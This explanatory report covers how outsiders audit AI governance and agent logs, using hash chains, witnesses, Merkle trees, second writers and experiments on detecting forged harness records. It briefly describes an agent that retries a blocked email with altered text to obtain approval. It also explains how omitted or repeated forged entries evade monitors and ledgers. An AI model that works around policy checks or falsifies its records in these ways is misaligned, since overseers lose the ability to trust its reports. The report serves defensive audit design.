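# Outside auditors and witnesses for AI system logs and decisions

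## What a governance log is and what outsiders can check

A governance log is a dated record of what an AI system did and what people decided about it, such as test results, approvals, waivers and releases. The organisation that keeps the log, its operator, is normally also the one whose conduct it describes, so a customer, regulator or court that relies on the log has to take the operator's word unless someone outside can check it. The methods for checking come from two older fields, cryptography and financial auditing. Cryptographic methods let outsiders detect that the operator has rewritten the log, even if they never read an entry. Financial auditors have methods for testing whether a company's books are true and complete. Outsiders need both kinds of method because a log can pass the cryptographic check and still be false.

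In a hypothetical dispute, a company releases an AI model on 5 March, and the model later turns out to have failed a safety test. The company says that its head of deployment approved the release on 4 March and that nobody saw the failed result until 6 March. Its log records the approval, the release and the failed test on those dates. A former employee says that staff saw the result on 3 March.

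An outsider can ask whether that log's entries have changed since the operator recorded them (integrity), whether each entry is true, and whether the log includes every event that belongs in it (completeness). Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, warn against mistaking integrity for completeness. They borrow a related distinction from financial auditing, where the international standard ISA 315 separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books include every event).

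Different outside parties answer these questions, and one organisation may play more than one of the parts.

| Role | What it works from | What it can establish | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Checkpoints: signed statements of the log's size and of one short fingerprint covering every entry so far | Nobody has rewritten the log since the witness last saw it | False entries, and events that nobody entered |
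| Monitor | The entries themselves | Some entry breaks a rule or should not be there | Plausible falsehoods, and events that nobody entered |
| Auditor | The entries and evidence from elsewhere | Whether a stated claim about the operator holds | Anything that left no evidence the auditor can obtain |
| Second writer | The events, as they happen | An independent record to set beside the operator's log | Events that take a route around it |

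### What goes into the log

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes such a log in detail. One of its motivating examples is a hypothetical bank whose mortgage chatbot has recommended an unsuitable product. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was running and who had approved it. In many real deployments, they would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper instead proposes a single chronological log fed from two sources.

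Software records technical events, such as a training run starting, an evaluation finishing, a deployment completing, the serving configuration changing or a guardrail firing, while people record decisions. An "Approval" authorises an action, such as using a dataset or deploying a model version. A "RiskWaiver" permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or scope. An "Attestation" records a statement, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Each decision entry includes its owner, the reasons or statement, the models or deployments it covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents such as a risk assessment.

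In the March dispute, the failed test is a technical event and the approval is a human decision, and their log entries can be wrong in different ways. Test software can write its entry as soon as a test ends, but the operator's engineers control that software. An approval enters the log only when a person puts it there. The program that Ojewale and colleagues released with their paper prompts for the decision's owner and rationale and stores the answers, so the owner field records only whom the person filling in the form named. The references field may be more useful, because if the head of deployment's approval cites a particular evaluation report, an outsider can at least ask what that report contained on 4 March.

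Ojewale and colleagues also suggest stricter rule sets for high-risk systems that require the log to contain a relevant approval before any deployment. A computer can check that rule, and the company in the dispute would pass the check.

### Whether anyone has changed the log

Changes can be detected with a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of data by a fixed public procedure. A common procedure, SHA-256, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the first eight to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who kept only the hash can therefore tell, years later, whether a text matches the original.

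In a hash chain, the operator computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. In a toy version simple enough to work out on paper, the operator represents each entry by its day in March. The starting hash is 1, and for each entry the operator multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the day and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the company's log originally showed the failed test on 3 March, and the company later moved it to 6 March.

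| Log as first written | Fingerprint | Log after rewriting | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test, 3 March | 10 | Approval, 4 March | 11 |
| Approval, 4 March | 74 | Release, 5 March | 82 |
| Release, 5 March | 23 | Failed test, 6 March | 80 |

An outsider who noted "three entries, 23" on the evening of 5 March will see that the log now gives 80 for its first three entries, and will know that someone has rewritten it. An outsider who first looks on 7 March will recompute the chain, find every step correct and learn nothing. (The toy has only a hundred possible fingerprints, so a forger could soon find false entries that also end in 23. With SHA-256 that search is hopeless.)

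A chain that only its keeper holds is therefore weak evidence. The operator can change an entry and recompute every hash after it, or drop the last few entries and leave a shorter chain with no broken link. Zhao and colleagues give a constructed example in which a signed and chained log verifies perfectly, but the auditor still cannot rule out that someone rewrote the whole chain. Ojewale and colleagues use a SHA-256 chain that starts from a fixed value, the word "GENESIS". They claim too much, where no outsider holds an earlier hash, when they write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. They do list external timestamping as one way to strengthen the log, and this is the part that matters to a sceptical outsider.

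A witness supplies the missing outside copy. It keeps the last checkpoint it saw and adds its signature, called a cosignature, to a newer one only after checking a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the newer log only adds entries to the older one. The witness doesn't need to read any entries, so the arrangement can be acceptable to an operator whose log contains trade secrets. Witnesses can also expose a split view, in which the operator shows one version of the log to a regulator and another to a customer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a system that signs a receipt for each logged AI policy decision, and concedes that the holder of the signing key could show different clients different histories unless the clients compare what they have seen or use an external witness.

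If a witness had cosigned a checkpoint on 5 March, the company could not have moved the test entry afterwards without the witness being able to prove it.

### Whether the entries are true

A witness does not check whether log entries are true, so it will cosign a checkpoint that covers a false one. Any later verification step that looks only at signatures will also accept that checkpoint. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which presents a system for sealing records of AI agents' runs, states that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and no downstream check will detect it. Beshane states that the receipt system records the user identities and timestamps that callers supply without authenticating them.

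To test the claims in the dispute, an auditor would want the login records behind the approval, the test server's own files, the messages between the testers and the release team, and an interview with the head of deployment. Even a genuine entry may support less than it appears to. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a confirmation recorded by an agent's own interface from an authorisation that a separate server issued for a particular action. The confirmation shows that something happened under a person's account, but not what that person understood or intended. An accurate record of an approval can also mislead when it is seen without the events around it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, and then retries with altered text and obtains human approval. An auditor who sees only the approved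 email cannot tell whether the agent was trying to get around the policy.

A monitor does cheaper, more continuous work, reading entries as they arrive and looking for ones that should not be there, such as a release with no prior approval or an approval in the name of someone who had already left the company. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader can catch from the record alone. They altered copies of 115 records of AI agents' runs, each in one place. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human annotators, by majority of three, flagged 37% and 10%. These rates are for careful forgeries, since the experimenters had refined the alterations until a strong model could not pick them out even with the original alongside. The records also covered single runs rather than a company's decisions. Still, the results give little reason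 to expect that a reader with only the log would spot a well-made false entry.

### Whether anything is missing

The company in the dispute may not have rewritten anything. If staff saw the failed result on 3 March but nobody entered it until 6 March, the chain is still sound, every cosignature is genuine, and the test entry correctly records when it was written. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) notes that when time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody back-dated the document. A witnessed checkpoint from 4 March would therefore be good evidence that the approval entry existed by then, but one from 6 March would not show when staff first saw the failed result.

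Logs can also have gaps that nobody intended. Dai and colleagues studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an AI model and its tools and record each run. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, rejects certain malformed or multiple requests from the model and saves neither the request nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs in one set, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made but still read as complete. In a separate test, the experimenters made another harness leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain still verified in all 28.

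A second writer exposed the gaps. The experimenters kept their own ledger, outside the harness, of the traffic between harness and model, and compared it with the harness's record. They counted entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the record as inventions. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed before the records existed, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. Financial auditors do much the same when they trace third-party confirmations into a company's books. Zhao and colleagues propose that technical guidance recommend naming a second writer for each class of consequential action in every deployment.

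The method only partly carries over to human decisions. Everything a harness sends to a model passes through one point, where a ledger can record it, but an executive can learn of a failed test in a conversation that leaves no record. Independence also depends on whose conduct is in question. Zhao and colleagues treat a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm as independent of the agent and its team, which is reasonable when the question is what the agent did. The March dispute is about the company's own conduct, so a gateway run by its IT department is a poor second writer. An outside laboratory that ran the safety test and kept its own record of sending the result on 3 March would be a much better one.

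### Where the methods come from

Haber and Stornetta wanted a digital equivalent of the scientist's bound notebook, whose sewn and numbered pages make tampering hard to hide. They linked each timestamp certificate to the one before it, so that a forger would have to fake the neighbours too. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used the idea since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*, which in effect made every reader a possible witness. In 1999 Schneier and Kelsey protected the entries that a computer had logged before an attacker took it over. In 2009 Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, dropped the assumption that the log's keeper is ever honest and required it to prove repeatedly that its present log is consistent with its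 past one. Their method needs about 3 KB to prove that an event is in a log of 80 million, where a plain hash chain might need 800 MB. Their "auditor" does the witness's job of comparing checkpoints, and they insist that tampering goes undetected if nobody checks. Certificate Transparency later used public logs of this kind, at internet scale, to record the certificates by which websites identify themselves to browsers.

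*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made the link to AI companies' promises. It argued that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can bear on, and recommended work on third-party auditing and audit trails. It judged that audit trails were "not yet a mature mechanism" for AI. Six years later, Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for building AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

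### The order of the work

Before a log holds many entries, the operator and the people who will rely on it settle which claims matter, which records would decide them and who should write those records. Witnesses start next, because no witness can later vouch for the period before its first checkpoint. The log's readers also have to decide how many cosignatures are enough. Only then can an auditor test entries against other evidence. The auditor needs access to the operator's systems and staff, and must state exactly what it verified. Whether a company does any of this depends on who pays the auditor, who is responsible for the auditor's mistakes, how many skilled people are available, and what the law requires. The European Union's AI Act will require many high-risk systems to support automatic logging from December 2027, but Zhao and colleagues observe that it does not specify which records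 would settle a given claim.

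## Deciding which records would settle a claim and who should write them

Suppose a company tells its customers that "a person approves every external email" that its AI agent sends. (An agent is an AI model that acts by calling software tools.) Two careful auditors could read the same logs and disagree about that statement. One might accept a click in a chat window as approval, while the other expects a permission that some separate system recorded. They might also look at different months, or leave out different kinds of email. Zhao and colleagues argue that the operator and the auditor should settle these points before anyone opens a log. In their terms, a claim is auditable once it fixes four things:

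- the policy it refers to, and the version of that policy;
- the actions and the period it covers;
- the records that would settle it and who writes each one, all of which the auditor must be able to obtain;
- the decision rule, which states in advance what evidence leads to what verdict.

The method comes from assurance work. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of past financial information, a practitioner checks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Zhao and colleagues make these into conditions that the claim itself must meet. "Our agent is safe" does not meet them because it names no policy, period or record.

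An auditor checking a claim that every action in scope met a policy can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one genuine action in scope broke the policy. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conformed. For example, a thousand compliant emails do not support the claim without evidence that there were no others. If neither condition is met, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

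Claims often cannot be decided because nobody recorded one necessary field. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule about a single action depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the action followed the rule, however many other events the log holds. For example, an auditor cannot apply a rule about who may receive documents to entries that record only "email sent". Zhao and colleagues find the same gap in a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not the action's arguments, such as the recipient.

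### The email case

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented firm whose agent reads one folder of documents, summarises them and emails them out. (This case is unrelated to the disputed model release, although both fall in March.) They rewrite the firm's statement about external email as follows.

| Element | What the worksheet fixes |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
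| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorisation server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | If the gateway's log is complete for March, it shows which emails went out, and the server's log should hold a grant for each |

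A grant is a permission that a separate program, the authorisation server, issues and records. The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single step. Zhao and colleagues defend batch approval against the objection that a person should approve every email separately. They argue that a stream of single approvals may lead people to trust the system and click through, and that an auditor can still check a batch approval against its stated limits. They advise operators to keep the completed worksheet with the public claim, so that customers can see how much narrower the rewritten claim is.

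The auditor then considers five states of the evidence. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. This broad permission may be a reason to change the configuration, but a configuration does not record what anyone sent, so the auditor cannot decide the March claim.

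State B adds the three logs for one email, tx-19. The agent's log names a grant. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user approved that grant, for the same recipient and the same attachment hash. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash it had computed itself. This email met the policy, but the claim about the whole month still needs a match for each of the other deliveries.

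State C concerns tx-23, an email with an attachment that went to a press address on 6 March. The gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but names no grant, and the server's log holds no grant that covers the email. These records contradict the March claim. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but nobody gave the kind of approval that P-7 requires. This verdict depends on the server's log being complete for the relevant period, which the case takes as given and a real auditor would have to test.

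In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the reference number that would link it to the other logs, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The email is therefore undecidable. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the lost log may have contained the approval. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate finding. That is fair to an honest firm, but it lets an operator who expects a bad verdict gain from losing the relevant file. They leave open whether a gap in the records should ever count as a violation. A customer could settle this with a contract that treats an undecidable verdict as a breach of the operator's duty to keep records.

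In State E, the agent's log contains three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The log otherwise looks more reliable than those in the other states, because its signature and hash chain both verify. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email. The case stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, establishes who sent the email.

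Record tx-23 alone contradicts the March claim, which would lack support even without that record. The firm runs all three systems, so a customer who distrusts the firm would want at least one record from outside it, such as the recipient's own copy of an email.

### Why no seal can show that a log is complete

State E is an example of a general result. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an operator could leave a violation out of its own log without changing any independent record, no signature, hash chain or outside checkpoint on that log can support a claim that covers every action.

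The proof compares two histories that leave the same log, as can happen with the toy hash chain from the disputed release (multiply by 7, add the day, keep the last two digits). In the first history, the agent sends two approved emails, on March 10 and 12, which produce the hashes 17 and 31. At the end of the month, a witness cosigns a checkpoint with two entries and the hash 31. In the second history, the agent also sends an unapproved email on March 20, but nobody logs it. The log still has two entries and the hash 31, and the witness's cosignature is still genuine.

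An auditor who has only the log and its seals sees the same evidence whether or not the third email was sent, and so must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the email was sent and "contradicted" would be wrong if it wasn't, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". A stronger hash function or more witnesses wouldn't help, because they protect only what is in the log, and the third email was never entered. A mail gateway outside the operator's control would help, because its log would list three emails if the third was sent and two if it wasn't.

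The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's own interface records that a person clicked "yes", the auditor cannot tell whether someone clicked or the software wrote the entry unprompted.

Designers of sealed logs increasingly acknowledge this limit. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which presents a defence for robots controlled by language models, considers an attacker who holds the entire log and can change, delete, insert or reorder entries. The attacker succeeds if the altered log still matches a hash stored elsewhere, which a sound hash function makes almost impossible. The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee that every event was logged when it happened.

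*HANSARD* (2026), a reference design for systems of several agents, narrows the gap. It places recorders at five points that an agent must pass to act: calls to a model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a skipped number. This works because the agents do not control the recorders. If the operator in the toy example had numbered its own entries, the email of the 20th would never have received a number, so none would have been skipped. The design also depends on agents having no other channel through which to act, which it lists as a remaining assumption.

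The proof assumes that independent writers record accurately and that the operator may omit actions but never invents them. An operator has little reason to invent its own violations, but it could easily invent something reassuring, such as a passed test. An experiment covered both omission and invention.

### Testing a record against an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues asked whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check the record the harness left. They used five harnesses, three of them coding products (aider, cline and opencode) and two research programs (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). The harnesses worked on fourteen software faults, eight modelled on failures in production systems and six from a public collection of real bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, with a model from Anthropic, making 140 runs. They then did another 140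 runs with a DeepSeek model and, on three of the harnesses, 84 with an OpenAI model.

Their evidence is somewhat weaker for the finding that none of sixteen agent frameworks, including these five, keeps a record that an outsider can check. AI models read the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. Models from two companies agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, but the human reviewers checked only other properties of the frameworks.

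Harness records helped three AI readers find what went wrong. They named the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of the first 140 runs when they had the record, and in 17% or fewer when they had only the final code. They were much worse at judging how good their evidence was. Each reader had to quote the passages it relied on and label who had written them. The readers labelled 87% to 96% of these quotations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check put the figure at 41% to 69%. Only 16% to 22% came from material written outside the harness. An auditor who uses an AI model to summarise a log should not also let it grade the evidence.

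To test whether anyone could detect false records, the experimenters altered records after the runs and made one harness write false ones while it ran. The rows below come from different sets of records, so small differences between them mean little.

| Check | False or altered records reported | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own hash chain | 0 of 28 | Not applicable |
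| The AI reader with the fewest false alarms | 56 of 115 | 6 of 115 |
| The AI reader that flagged the most | 98 of 115 | 48 of 115 |
| Human readers, by majority of three | 42 of 115 | 11 of 115 |
| An outside ledger, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the experimenters directly asked the reader with the fewest false alarms whether a record was faithful, it doubted 7 of 14 records from which the harness had left out a reply, and 5 of 13 honest ones. It doubted all 14 records with an invented sentence. That sentence reported a successful test run, but the record contained no output from one. A missing reply left no such mismatch for the reader to notice.

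The outside ledger has two parts. One copies everything that passes between the harness and the model, and the other logs each program that the harness starts and each file that changes. A short script splits the harness's record into pieces, such as a reply or a tool's output, then checks for pieces missing from the ledger and ledger entries missing from the record.

Harnesses legitimately write a few things that never reach the model, so the script needs a list of exemptions, and such a list can make the results look better than they are. In an earlier test on 115 pairs of altered and unaltered records, the script caught 109 of the alterations. With only the exemptions that the experimenters had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. With exemptions that they added after reading those records, it flagged one. They therefore fixed every rule before the 84 runs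 with the OpenAI model, which produced the last row of the table. To check that the rules were not too lenient to flag anything, they also compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the script flagged all 199. When they later added the remaining two harnesses under the same rules, the script caught 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged no unaltered records.

### What the ledger missed

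The hardest case is a harness that gives the model the same false result that it writes in the record. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failing test's output to a pass before the output reached either the model or the record. The half of the ledger that copies model traffic therefore contained the false pass. The other half had logged the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes and that is normally zero only on success. Checking the exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

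The ledger even misled one AI reader. Two of these runs ended with the fault still present, and the reader correctly said so when it had only the record. When it also had the ledger, it said the agent had fixed the fault in both runs. The ledger repeated a lie already in the record, and the reader took the repetition as confirmation. A second writer is therefore useful only where it observes the event directly, as with the exit code and the attachment hash that the mail gateway computed.

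The experimenters found another gap when they gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false item to each of 100 records. The script caught all 65 forgeries that contained new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because that sentence was already in the ledger. A stricter version of the script, which lets each ledger entry support only one piece of the record, still missed most of the repeats because it made an exception for messages that repeated an earlier one in full. After the experimenters limited that exception to tool outputs, the stricter version caught all 50 forgeries in the second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. Approval logs have the same weakness if an operator can copy a genuine approval from one release to another. P-7 guards against this by tying each grant to a recipient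 and an attachment's hash.

The final tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger holds only its exit code, not its text. One of the two alterations the ledger missed in the 84 runs was to a final tool output.

It also matters who keeps the ledger. The experimenters assumed an honest operator, then tested that assumption by comparing the ledger with the model provider's copies. Within 24 hours, they retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. Where a copy is missing, an outsider has to trust the operator's ledger. An auditor who arrives months later should not count on such copies unless someone has already collected them or arranged for the provider to keep them.

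The overhead appears modest. The logging added about a millisecond to each model call, and the ledger took up 2.78 times the space of the records, although 1.08 times would have been enough. Nian and colleagues describe a stricter gateway, Aegis, which checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs and signs a record of the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

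These results deserve a good deal of weight for short software tasks. Dai and colleagues registered their predictions before each experiment and reported every failure. Of the 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written. But the experiment had a single operator and did not cover decisions made by people.

### Practical second writers

A good candidate for the second writer is the party an action must reach to take effect, such as the bank for a payment or the customer for a refusal. Financial auditors rely on such parties when they write directly to a company's bank or customers for confirmation.

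| Action | Second writer | What its record can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model for a decision | The model's provider | The exact request and reply, and when they passed | What the agent then did, and calls to any other provider |
| Sending an email | The mail gateway | The account, recipient, time and attachment hash | Messages by another route, and who was using the account |
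| Approving an action | The authorisation server | Which account approved what, and when | Actions for which nobody sought a grant, and what the approver understood |
| Paying someone | The bank | The payee, amount and date | The reason for the payment, and accounts at other banks |
| Refusing a loan or closing an account | The affected customer | What the customer was told, and when | The internal reasons, and customers whom the auditor never reaches |
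| Testing a model for safety | An outside laboratory | The result, and when the laboratory sent it | Who read it, and any tests the company ran itself |

A company whose systems an agent has entered could also provide the records, because it keeps its own logs, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

One party's records rarely cover a whole episode. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for agent audit trails, assesses harm across the whole sequence of events: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, whom the system consulted and where the command ran. Different parties may hold the records of each step. Those records need a shared reference number, or the auditor will have several accurate logs and no way to join them, which was part of the problem with tx-31.

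A gateway doesn't record actions that bypass it. If the agent in the email case had used a personal webmail account, the gateway's log would still have looked complete, and an auditor might have judged a false claim to be supported. The operator can close the other routes, as Dai and colleagues did when they confined each of the 84 runs to a network whose only exit was the logging point, and no outside connection succeeded. Alternatively, the auditor can look for effects at the receiving end, for instance by asking a sample of outside recipients what they received. I expect an auditor to want some evidence from the receiving end even when the system is well sealed, because the claim that no other route exists usually comes from the operator.

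Collusion is harder to deal with, because if the operator and the second writer agree to leave something out, their records will still match. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the service that receives an agent's request sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and file it in a public log. The owner can later search the log for all receipts linked to the agent's access token. The agent doesn't control this record, but a service colluding with the agent can sign a false receipt or file none. The owner also relies on the log to return every matching receipt, since an inclusion proof shows only that a returned receipt is in the log.

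The best protection against a false record is a second writer whom the falsehood would harm. A customer whom a company wrongly refused has good reason to keep the refusal letter, while a supplier that depends on the company for most of its income may not want to contradict it. For serious claims, it makes sense to add two such writers with different interests, so that a cover-up would need both to cooperate. Each extra record also exposes more private information, and Zhao and colleagues advise that a second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs.

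Operators need to make these arrangements before the events, because reconstruction afterwards is a poor substitute. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in agents' text so that an auditor without logs can work out which agent wrote which part, though it cannot establish whether anyone approved an action. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in its main tests, but only 22% to 24% at the level of agents when the experimenters removed all identifiers.

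### A release decision as an auditable claim

The company in the disputed release says that nobody saw the failed safety test until 6 March. No records could support that claim, because a tester might have mentioned the result in a corridor. A narrower claim is that no failed result reached the release team's email accounts before the release on 5 March. An email gateway's log could contradict that, as could an outside laboratory's record of sending the result on 3 March. Even if records supported the narrower claim, they would not show what people knew.

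The company could instead adopt a policy whose violations leave evidence. The policy might require every release approval to list the hash of each report the outside laboratory had issued on that model by then. The claim would then be that every release in March met version 1 of this policy. The laboratory would keep a numbered list of its reports, and the operator's log would show the approvals. Customers or the company that hosts the model could confirm the release dates.

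A failing laboratory report issued on 3 March contradicts the claim if the approval of 4 March does not list it. The claim is supported if every release has an approval whose list matches the laboratory's, but only for tests that the laboratory ran. The head of deployment may not have read a listed report, but could not deny that the approval covered it. These conclusions assume that the approval entry existed on 4 March in its present form, which the operator cannot prove from its own log without a witness.

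## How a witness detects rewritten history

A witness could do its job with a hash chain like the one in the disputed release, but the operator would have to send the witness a hash for every new entry. Large public logs instead use a Merkle tree, which is essentially the structure behind Crosby and Wallach's short proofs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the rules for building one.

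### Building the tree

The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left. This last hash, the root, changes if any entry changes. A checkpoint contains the root, along with the log's name and size.

Suppose the company's log has one entry for each of the first six days of March: a risk assessment, the start of the safety test, the failed test, the approval, the release and a customer's complaint. In this simplified example, each entry's own hash is its day in March. To combine two hashes, the operator multiplies the left one by 7, adds the right one and keeps the last two digits. The last column below shows what happens if the company later changes the date of the failed test from 3 March to 6 March.

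| Hash | Combines | As first written | After changing entry three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Entries 1 and 2 | 7 × 1 + 2 = 9 | 9 |
| Second pair | Entries 3 and 4 | 7 × 3 + 4 = 25 | 7 × 6 + 4 = 46 |
| R4, the root of the first four entries | First and second pairs | 7 × 9 + 25 = 88 | 7 × 9 + 46 = 109, so 09 |
| Third pair | Entries 5 and 6 | 7 × 5 + 6 = 41 | 41 |
| R6, the root of all six entries | R4 and third pair | 7 × 88 + 41 = 657, so 57 | 7 × 9 + 41 = 104, so 04 |

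When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left side of the tree covers the largest power of two below that number (here four) and the right side covers the rest, so the six-entry tree still contains R4. Real trees use a hash function such as SHA-256. They also put one marker byte before an entry and a different one before a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

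### Checking that the log has only grown

On the evening of 4 March, a witness cosigns the checkpoint "four entries, 88". On 6 March the company sends it a new checkpoint, "six entries, 57", with a consistency proof of one hash, 41. The witness takes 88 from its own records, multiplies it by 7, adds 41 and gets 657. The last two digits, 57, match the new root, so the witness cosigns the new checkpoint.

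Suppose the company changes entry three before it sends the new checkpoint, making the new root 04. The witness still calculates 57 from its stored 88, which does not match, so it refuses to sign. The company cannot replace 88 with 09, because the witness uses its own copy of the old root, so the company can only change the proof. In the toy version, it could pass by sending 88 instead of 41, since 7 × 88 + 88 = 704, but SHA-256 rules out such forgeries in practice.

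Most consistency proofs need several hashes, because the older log rarely fills a whole branch of the newer tree. If the log grows from six entries to seven, the proof contains the hashes 88 for the first four entries, 41 for the next two and 7 for the last. The witness combines 88 and 41 and checks that the result is 57, the old root. It then combines 41 and 7 into 94, and 88 and 94 into 10, which must match the new root. Since the same hashes produce both roots, the first six entries must be the same in both logs.

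An inclusion proof works similarly. To show a customer that the failed test is the third of the six entries, the company sends that entry and three hashes: 4 for the approval, 9 for the first pair and 41 for the third pair. The customer hashes the entry to get 3, then combines 3 and 4 into 25, 9 and 25 into 88, and 88 and 41 into 57, which is the root in the cosigned checkpoint.

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes. An inclusion proof in a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds one more hash. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit for consistency proofs, which is 21 hashes for a million entries. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured inclusion proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, in a log of 10,000 agent actions.

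*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from C2SP (the Community Cryptography Specification Project), sets out what a witness must do with each request:

1. Check the operator's signature against the logs and keys on the witness's own list.
2. Check that the proof starts from the size of the last checkpoint the witness cosigned for this log. If the log has not grown, the root must be identical.
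3. Check the consistency proof.
4. Save the new checkpoint, and only then return a cosignature with the time on it.

The witness has to compare sizes and save the checkpoint in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could leave the smaller checkpoint saved after the witness has signed the larger one, and the operator could then replace the entries between the two.

### What each kind of rewriting leaves behind

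The table assumes that a witness cosigned a checkpoint covering the original entries before the operator rewrote anything.

| Rewriting | What exposes it | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | The consistency proof fails | The old cosigned checkpoint and the new one with the operator's signature |
| Deleting an entry from the middle | The consistency proof fails, because later entries move up | The same two checkpoints, and any inclusion proof that someone kept for the deleted entry |
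| Inserting an entry among old ones | The consistency proof fails, because later entries move down | The same two checkpoints |
| Reordering entries | The consistency proof fails, because a hash depends on which input comes first | The same two checkpoints |
| Backdating, by adding an entry at the end with an early date | The witness finds nothing wrong, but a reader can compare the entry's position with the log's size on the claimed date | An archived checkpoint from around that date |
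| Rolling back to a shorter log | The witness refuses any size below the last one it signed | The longer cosigned checkpoint |
| Showing a split view | A witness that has signed one version refuses the other | Two checkpoints with the operator's signature, equal sizes and different roots |
| Starting a fresh log under a new name | No proof fails, but a reader can see that the name has changed and the old log has stopped | The old log's cosigned checkpoints |

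If on 7 March the company added an approval dated 4 March, the approval would be entry seven, but the archived checkpoint of 6 March shows that the log had only six entries then. The checkpoint shows only that the entry was late, which can happen honestly when someone forgets to file it.

The witness will not sign a shorter log, but the company can still attempt a rollback by showing a customer a genuine cosigned checkpoint from last month and leaving out everything since. Readers can guard against this by checking the date on the cosignature and rejecting old ones. The C2SP specification leaves open how monitors should protect themselves against an operator that shows them an out-of-date log.

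A fresh log is harder to deal with because a witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. The contract or regulation that relies on the log should therefore specify the log's name, its signing key, and who must approve a change to either.

A single witness can show that the log it sees has only grown. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that detecting split views takes several witnesses, because an operator could show different versions of the log to different witnesses.

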